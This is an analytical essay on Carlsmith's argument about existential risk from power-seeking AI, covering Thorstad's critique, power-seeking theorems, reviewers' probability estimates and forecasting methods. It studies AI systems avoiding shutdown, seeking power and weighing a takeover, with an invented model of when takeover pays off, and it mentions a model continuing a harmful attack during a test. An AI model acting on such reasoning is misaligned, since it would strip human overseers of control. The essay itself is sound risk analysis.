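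Thorstad seems mostly right that Carlsmith's argument can't support Disempowerment and Catastrophe without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he overstates what Carlsmith has to show. Carlsmith's premises require only that *some* deployed systems seek power in this way. If one agent in a hundred did and someone deployed it, the other 99 wouldn't necessarily stop it. Disempowerment also concerns the combined effect of all the systems. Many systems that each wanted a bit more money or freedom might start to take power from people before any of them wanted to rule the world, though Carlsmith has since written that he expects takeover scenarios to involve AI systems aiming directly at takeover at some point.

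Thorstad also restates the six premises without their conditions, which hides that Carlsmith put numbers on part of this gap. If Alignment difficulty and the premises before it are true, Carlsmith gives a 26% chance (65% times 40%) that power-seeking goes on to disempower humanity. But the 65% and 40% mix what the systems would attempt with whether they would succeed, so we can't infer from them how likely he thought Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was.

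### The informal argument

People often defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by saying that misaligned systems will be common and would want enough power to disempower humans. Thorstad replies that whether they would want this depends on how misaligned they are. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss.

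The usual evidence comes from much simpler failures. One program, rewarded when it could see few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when placed somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they scale up, because language models understand instructions so much better. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

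This is the weakest part of his case, because the difficulty Carlsmith had in mind was motivation, not understanding. Someone can pass an ethics exam and still commit fraud, and Mythos 5 continued an attack that it could usually identify as harmful.

Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a test, not to rule people. But systems with a real chance of taking control don't seem to exist yet, so the lack of examples is weak evidence.

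### The theorems

The informal arguments had not persuaded sceptics, so several researchers tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and chooses the path with the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave.

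Suppose, as a simplified case, that the agent can either enter the "off" state or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states it likes best. If we assign four different rewards to these states at random, "off" gets the highest one only a quarter of the time, so the agent does better by staying on in the other three quarters. With 99 other states, it does better by staying on 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if one choice leaves open all the options that another does, or a relabelled copy of them, it is the better choice for at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the other is.

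Thorstad makes three objections. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent might want to stay on to save the whales. "Power" in the theorems means being in a good position to get what one wants, which is compatible with wanting to help people. He also mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

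He then imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can go from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Adding a Dreamland may therefore be an easy way to make AI safe or, more plausibly, an intelligent agent would notice that all its states are much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to whether the agent would avoid being switched off.

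His last objection is that counting possible goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to have them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, he robs her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values have him commit a crime. But he doesn't become more likely to be a criminal when someone thinks of more crimes. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and an AI's values will come from its training, which doesn't select them at random.

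These objections seem strong against anyone who uses the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. They do little to weaken Carlsmith's case, because he cites Turner's work only in footnotes, as a formal version of a similar argument. He has also made the last objection himself, and credits it to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The fact that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, for example, is no reason to think that your car won't start.

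In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by choosing them at random, and finds that power is useful for most of them. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. For example, if one key opens rooms A and B and another opens rooms C and D, neither key gives more power to agents in general. He thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent would have little reason to turn down an option that let it bring about any outcome it liked.

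Tarsney therefore gives Carlsmith some support, but mainly in the most extreme cases. He also says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, because it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

### Carlsmith's answer

Thorstad concludes that researchers should say exactly what they mean by "power" and "disempowerment", since some kinds of disempowerment would fall well short of a catastrophe. He also thinks they should stop trying to derive dangerous behaviour from almost no assumptions. In his view, showing that AI systems will seek power in a worrying way requires substantive claims about how the systems work, how they learn and how people train them.

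Carlsmith has apparently not replied to the 2026 paper, but he had already conceded a good deal of this. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) complains that arguments for AI risk tend to jump from "this agent has goals" to "of course it will try to take over". He calls his own report "somewhat guilty" of this and credits Thorstad, Gallow and Garfinkel, among others, with pushing back earlier. In an essay from February 2025, he says he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An AI may have *some* reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to.

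He compares it to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values cooperating with people at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it also dislikes the lying and violence involved, and this takes 15 off the value of success, takeover is worth at most 85 and it should never try. But if it is certain to succeed and can find a method it doesn't mind using, it will try even when it values cooperating at 99.

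This is why Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends so heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If they can, Goal Realization is nearly enough to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Otherwise, you have to examine the AI's goals in detail. Tarsney reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

This conclusion is awkward for the 2021 report, in which Carlsmith deliberately put less weight on one system dominating the world. He therefore needed another reason to think that AI systems would find power worth seeking, and he now admits that he didn't give one in enough detail. In the 2025 essay he expects future AI agents to plan and to care about outcomes, but he finds the argument that their incentives will favour seeking power "much less clear". He is still worried, because he thinks people are on track to build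 AI systems that could together disempower humanity unless people manage to restrict them or the systems choose not to.

Changing the invented numbers also shows what people disagree about. If the AI valued cooperating at only 5, it would try to take over even with a 10% chance of success. One commenter under the 2024 essay expected something like this, because he thought such an AI would share almost none of our values. Another wrote that an AI could sell its labour, get rich lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips without the expense of a war. Researchers could learn something about this by varying an existing model's chance of getting caught, or how much it gains by behaving well, and seeing whether it acts differently.

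It's hard to tell whether these concessions changed Carlsmith's estimate. He has published no new credence for Alignment difficulty, and his double-digit figure of November 2025 came after both essays. A critic could say that he gave up a step in the argument without changing his overall estimate. Carlsmith says that weighing costs and benefits was already part of his picture in 2021, and the report partly supports this. He wrote there that most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but will cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He may therefore have allowed for this in the original 40%, but readers can't check whether he did.

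### A rule about evidence

Lakatos's negative heuristic is a rule rather than a claim about the world, so a rule about what counts as evidence might protect an argument better than any assumption could. Carlsmith overheard a remark in 2018 that amounts to such a rule. The speaker, worried that AI systems might develop unintended goals from training, took experiments as a reason for concern but would accept "only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning those that rely on reasoning alone.

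Carlsmith rejects the rule, though he admits the remark was offhand. He also complains about people who make no confident predictions about events before everyone dies, except the ones they later want credit for.

The rule makes more sense as advice about what to do. An inspector might close a bridge because of one crack and keep it closed until she sees the engineers' calculations, even if it shows no sign of falling down. Another day without a collapse is some evidence that the bridge is sound, but not enough to risk people's lives on. Carlsmith accepts something similar about AI, since he thinks things could look fairly fine until they go very wrong. Good results should therefore reassure us less, though they should still reassure us somewhat.

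Someone could reject the rule in principle and follow it in practice, so we should check how Carlsmith treats his own evidence. The main experiment he cites for instrumental convergence is a game of hide and seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. It didn't reward either team for touching the blocks and ramps in that world, but both learned to take control of them.

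Carlsmith doesn't say whether he would have counted it against the hypothesis if the agents had ignored the blocks, and he could easily have replied that they were too simple. But he does give reasons not to make too much of the result. It isn't clear that the agents were planning, nobody had tried to stop them taking the blocks, and the experiment seems to have been designed to see whether they would use tools. Someone following the one-sided rule would have had no reason to mention them.

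### Applying the four tests

This table gives the answers for Carlsmith himself. Other people who worry about AI might well get different ones.

| Claim | Blame | Abandonment | Credence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agency is a powerful force | No sign of it | Yes | No | No |
| Building smarter agents is playing with fire | No sign of it | Yes | Mostly yes | No |
| Instrumental convergence | No | Very nearly | No | No |
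| Objectives explain what AI systems do | Partly | Probably not | No | No |

Instrumental convergence was the strongest candidate for a hard core, because Carlsmith's case would be seriously weakened without it. He says that if AI systems didn't seek power, it would be much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a problem before it became existential. (An AI might want power for its own sake, but he treats that as a side issue.) But he doesn't protect the hypothesis from refutation. He calls it empirical, describes the kind of system that would count against it, and has criticized his own argument for it in print.

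The assumption about objectives gets a "partly" on Blame because Carlsmith says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that a system with bad objectives could be expected to seek power where that would help. If a very capable system didn't seek power, someone could answer that it wasn't really an APS system, which is like defining "pure" chlorine as chlorine with a whole-number weight. But the more systems this answer excludes, the lower the probabilities of Timelines and Incentives have to be. Carlsmith also names his abstractions of planning and strategic awareness among his top candidates for ways the argument might mislead.

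Carlsmith's argument could probably do without objectives. In a footnote he sketches a version that never mentions them. If a system reliably produces a certain kind of result in many complicated situations, we might expect it to do the same in a new situation where gaining power is the way to get that result. He thinks the argument is stronger with objectives.

Carlsmith assumes that intelligent agency is powerful, much as a weather forecaster assumes that energy is conserved. He relies on this assumption heavily and with good reason, but it could still turn out to be less true than he thinks. If brilliant AI systems changed very little over a period of years, that would be evidence against it.

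The remaining assumption, "playing with fire", is the closest thing to a hard core in the report. It is very hard to refute, because someone can play with fire for years without getting burned. It is also partly a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. If Carlsmith's estimate fell from 10% to 1%, he could keep using the phrase without shielding it from any evidence, because using it commits him to no more than a small chance of disaster. He has said that he would feel a lot less worried if one of the premises proved false, so evidence can change how worried he is even if he keeps the phrase. The phrase is also not part of the calculation, so the six numbers would still multiply to 5.1% without it.

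## What reviewers kept, what they rejected, and what their numbers are worth

Other people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, so we can check whether someone who uses the list has to accept any part of it.

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review Carlsmith's draft, and twelve of them let it publish their answers. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The table shows Carlsmith's original credences, those of seven reviewers, and the superforecasters' medians. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo are AI researchers who later worked at OpenAI, and David Wallace is a philosopher of physics.

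| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
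| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest.

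### Is any premise common ground?

For each of the six premises, at least one person in the table gives a probability below 50%. Carlsmith gives Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment only 40% each, assuming the earlier premises hold. He therefore thinks each is more likely false than true, whereas no Newtonian thought that about the law of gravitation.

Reviewers came closest to agreeing on Incentives. Everyone in the table who gave it a number, except Thorstad, put it at 80% or more. But three of the five reviewers left out of the table put it at only 50%. Some of the agreement may also be imitation, since four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly 80%, the figure in the report they were reviewing, and Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's six credences.

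Thorstad and Kokotajlo both give 98% to Catastrophe, the premise that it would be a disaster for humanity to permanently lose all power to AI. Their totals still differ by a factor of about three million because they disagree about most of the earlier premises.

### Where the low estimates come from

One way to find the premise most responsible for a reviewer's low estimate is to replace their credences with Carlsmith's, one at a time, and see which replacement raises the estimate most.

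For Wallace it is Timelines. Raising his 10% to Carlsmith's 65% takes his total from 1.7% to 11%, more than double Carlsmith's. He doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but worried more than Carlsmith about what would happen if they did. With Timelines and Incentives both at 100%, as they nearly are in 2026, his other numbers give 21%, compared with 9.9% for Carlsmith. Wallace might not accept this calculation, because he suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all, and doubted that they would teach it goals by anything as crude as training data. If APS systems have arrived through training on data, he has reason to revise his 30% for Alignment difficulty, probably upwards.

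Timelines lowers Aschenbrenner's total the most, but his estimates for Disempowerment and Catastrophe also each roughly halve it compared with Carlsmith's. He expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily in most scenarios, and thought that any they failed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, perhaps even better ones than ours. Garfinkel differs most from Carlsmith on Alignment difficulty, because he found it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power.

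Thorstad's total depends on two extreme numbers, 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment. Carlsmith gives 40% for both, so the first makes Thorstad's total 400 times smaller and the second makes it 80 times smaller. Replacing either one with Carlsmith's number leaves the total below 0.01%, while replacing both raises it to 0.7%.

The superforecasters gave their lowest probability, 5%, to Disempowerment. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. But their last three premises multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. That disagreement is hard to settle because there is very little evidence so far on the last three premises.

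The first two premises can be scored provisionally. Carlsmith gave a 52% chance that both are true, Wallace 8%, Thorstad 15% and Kokotajlo 69%. The superforecasters gave 72%, but they answered two years after Carlsmith and had seen GPT-4. If both premises are true, the likelihood ratio favours Carlsmith over Wallace by 6.5 to 1. That would be a real success for Carlsmith, though a forecaster who is right about when AI will arrive can still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

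### A programme or a questionnaire?

The reviewers used the six premises much as two doctors might use the same checklist for appendicitis. The doctors can reach opposite conclusions, and neither has to believe beforehand that the patient has it. If the premises were the core of a research programme, someone who puts the risk at 0.00002% could hardly use them as comfortably as someone who puts it at 65%.

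Not every reviewer fully adopted Carlsmith's list of premises. Soares replaced it with three questions, Wallace gave no number for the Catastrophe premise, and one anonymous reviewer wanted a simpler, less precise argument. Another put the probability of Catastrophe far below 0.1%, possibly because they misread the premise.

A study of a different group suggests that people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. However,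 podcast guests may not argue as they would in a written review.

These results fit the view that the argument is a set of empirical bets, but they also suggest that Carlsmith's list omits some important ones. According to Koçak and colleagues, some optimists argued that AI would lack the drives that might make it harm people, because people design it and it doesn't evolve, while pessimists often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Neither claim is on the list, though either would affect several of the six premises at once.

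### When the total doesn't match the premises

Most of the reviewers' totals equal the product of their credences in the premises, presumably because the reviewers multiplied them. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%.

He might have been allowing for catastrophes that the premises leave out. In that case, evidence refuting one premise would remove the 44% but leave the other 21 points. Or he might have thought that his six credences were too low, since his review raised the multiple-stage fallacy. Raising the typical credence from 87% to 93% is enough to move the total from 44% to 65%, and most people wouldn't notice so small a change in their own opinions. The whole 65% would then depend on the premises, but nobody could tell which ones he believed more strongly than he had said.

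The superforecasters' figures have a proportionally larger gap, since their medians for the premises multiply to 0.2% and their median total is 1%. But the product of the medians can differ from the median total even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 20% to both, so her total is 4%. Another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 90% and 20%, so each of them gets 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the median total is 18%.

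The gap could therefore come entirely from the way Good Judgment summarised the answers. It could also mean that the superforecasters saw more risk than their premise estimates implied, and some of their other answers support this. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, arrives by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it does, it gets out of control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of their six premise estimates. However, the two figures cover a much longer period, and they also summarise a group's answers.

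Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found smaller gaps when he put an adapted version of the premises to 42 people interested in the subject. The product of their average credences was 18.7%, while the average of their direct estimates was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

We should expect some gap in this direction, since Carlsmith's own allowance for catastrophes outside the premises was about 16% to 28% of the total risk. The gap is 19% of the total for all of Bates's respondents and 24% for the experts, so neither needs a special explanation. Kokotajlo's gap is 33% of his total, which is a little high. The superforecasters' gap is 79%, which is far too large to explain this way, so either the medians are misleading or many superforecasters held an opinion about the total that didn't come from their estimates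 for the premises.

### Carlsmith's answer to the superforecasters

Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. He gave three reasons for not moving further. The arguments in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

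We can test whether these reasons protect his estimate by asking if they would also have stopped him from raising it had the superforecasters said 25%. The first two would have applied equally. The third would not, because he expected numbers lower than his own, so a higher one would have surprised him and should have moved him more. That difference is legitimate if he really expected something near 1%, but he doesn't appear to have written down what he expected, so readers have to trust him.

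Carlsmith's point about track records is good. People become superforecasters by doing well on questions that usually resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record on questions like Disempowerment. But that includes Carlsmith, so the point gives him no reason to trust his own number more than the superforecasters', and both have to be judged on the arguments.

He also compared himself to the specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project where experts and superforecasters debated extinction risks and still disagreed significantly afterwards. This shows that his reaction was normal, though the specialists might also have been protecting their estimates.

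His response looks like ordinary disagreement, but "somewhat" is too vague to check that. If he had started at 10% and averaged in the superforecasters' 1%, he would have ended up at 8.2% by giving it a fifth of the weight, or 9.8% by giving it a fiftieth. Both count as moving somewhat, but they imply very different opinions of the superforecasters.

### Are these numbers bets?

Carlsmith's own estimates ranged from about 1% to 40% or more, depending on his mood, so the numbers are less precise than this comparison has so far treated them. In a footnote to the report, he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

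If someone has a credence of 5% in a catastrophe, she should be willing to pay $4 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, and to sell the same ticket for $6 (ignoring the difficulty of collecting). If she will buy only below 10 cents and sell only above $40, she won't bet at any price in between. Even so, the number in the middle of a wide range can still be useful. A doctor who thinks a patient could live for anything from three months to five years still knows something, and the family will want her best guess.

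The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects even that use, at least for governments. It gives the example of two people who announce an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, because stating a probability doesn't justify it. Carlsmith could agree, since he published a long argument with his numbers. The objection is stronger against people who quote his "over 10%" alone, because the credences he published multiply to only 5%. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) found that researchers in this field often repeated figures from badly applied methods when sounder estimates were available.

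Thorstad thinks stating credences is often harmful, although he is fairly sympathetic to Bayesianism. In the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) criticises people who defend a bold claim about the future by giving it a modest probability, such as 1%, and pointing out that the stakes are enormous. He objects that they have "manufactured" the 1%. He thinks most bold claims about the distant future should get tiny probabilities unless someone argues for them, because there are so many competing claims. For example, he would put less than one in 10<sup>100</sup> on a future in which somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to endless Christmas carols. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people he criticised, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the numbers were illustrative.

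In his report, Carlsmith argues for each premise at length. But one of his readers would be shielding the conclusion from criticism if, whenever she lost an argument about the 10%, she answered that even 1% would be alarming. She would be right about that, though she would still need a reason to believe the 1%.

However, Thorstad's rule is hard to apply to his own 0.1% for Alignment difficulty. The claim that APS systems will be much harder to align than to build has only one alternative, that they won't be, and that alternative is no more detailed. Since the claim isn't one of a thousand competing stories about the far future, a credence of 0.1% needs as much argument as a credence of 99.9%.

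### Asking for more than one number

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks experts use one number to answer several questions. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, because two are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If somebody asks for a probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance, and it closes when you have seen every side. Grossi makes a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe.

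Two experts can both give catastrophe a 25% probability and mean different things. One is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other is 0.1% certain that it will and 0.3% certain that it won't, and doesn't know about the remaining 99.6%. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is 100% minus the certainty that it won't happen, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

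This would help with Carlsmith's list, which gives 40% to both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. There is much less evidence about Disempowerment, so someone who still gave 40% to both should have a much wider gap between Belief and Plausibility for Disempowerment.

But relying on Plausibility is dangerous, since it can be high merely because people know so little. The ghost that makes no noise and never shows up on camera has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, which could lead to more aggressive policy, and a sceptic could fairly object to that.

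The method also gives unstable results when Lohn combines experts' estimates. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and leave the rest unassigned, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes and that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

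Bayesians have their own way to express ignorance, by how easily evidence moves a credence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed another, badly bent one. A Bayesian might give each a 50% chance of heads, but ten heads in a row would change only the second credence much. So a reader could gauge how much evidence is behind Carlsmith's 40% by asking him what would move it, and how far. Lohn recommends two simpler questions, which need no new mathematics: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

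### Multiplying distributions

Bates also tried not to rely on a single number. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates summarised them as a 1.6% risk. This isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because Bates set no deadline for the catastrophe and assumed that somebody invents AGI.

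Many of the results are low because one low credence makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four credences of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to about 1%.

The 1.6% also depends on the type of average. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low results a lot of influence. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 25%, but Bates's method gives 9%. When a commenter asked about this, Bates multiplied the ordinary averages for each premise and got about 9.7%. The same 42 people's answers can therefore give 1.6%, 9.7%, 18.7% or 23.2%, depending on how someone combines them.

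Bates describes his results as possible worlds, some much more dangerous than others, so the overall chance of disaster is the ordinary average of the chances in each world. A defender of the geometric mean said that it has the best record for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but that would only be a good reason to use it for pooling opinions.

It is also doubtful that the spread of people's estimates shows how much the risk varies across possible worlds. One person might think that humanity's survival is a coin toss. Another might think that alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly hopeless. Both would answer 50%, so the survey results wouldn't show how their views differ. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which uses Carlsmith's report as its example, recommends stating uncertainty as explicit probability distributions. This problem would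 be smaller if each person supplied a distribution.

Bates says the average matters less than finding out whether the risk is high or low. His survey gives some reason to look at Disempowerment. The experts' answers were close to the whole group's on every other premise, but on this one the experts averaged 76% and the whole group 57%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree most on this premise.

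### Questions that resolve sooner

Nobody can check Disempowerment directly in time to use the answer, so forecasters need earlier events that bear on it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Persuasion Tournament, has developed a method called conditional trees for finding them. Forecasters suggest events that could happen within a few years, then estimate how likely each event is and how likely the final outcome would be if the event did or didn't happen. The most useful events are those that forecasters are unsure of and that would change their estimates of the final outcome a lot.

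For example, a question might ask whether, by the end of 2030, some company will keep selling an AI agent for a month after independent investigators find that it has been acquiring money or computing power against the company's wishes. The estimates here are invented:

| | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 30% | 10% | 17% | 7% |
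| Sceptic | 5% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

If the event happens, the worried forecaster will have given it six times the sceptic's probability, and the ratio between their estimates of catastrophe will be much smaller. If it doesn't, the sceptic gets a small advantage, and the worried forecaster has already said she will lower her estimate to 7%, so she can't easily decide afterwards that the result was irrelevant. Carlsmith's six credences don't commit him to anything like this, but he or anyone else could add such questions.

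This may still not lead people to agree. In an earlier project, the Institute brought together a group worried about AI, who put the chance of it causing human extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and a group of sceptics, who put it at about 0.1%. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured discussion produced little agreement. Lohn notes that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful. No single event by 2030 could settle that disagreement, but people might trust such arguments more, or less, after seeing how a few dozen predictions based on them turned out.
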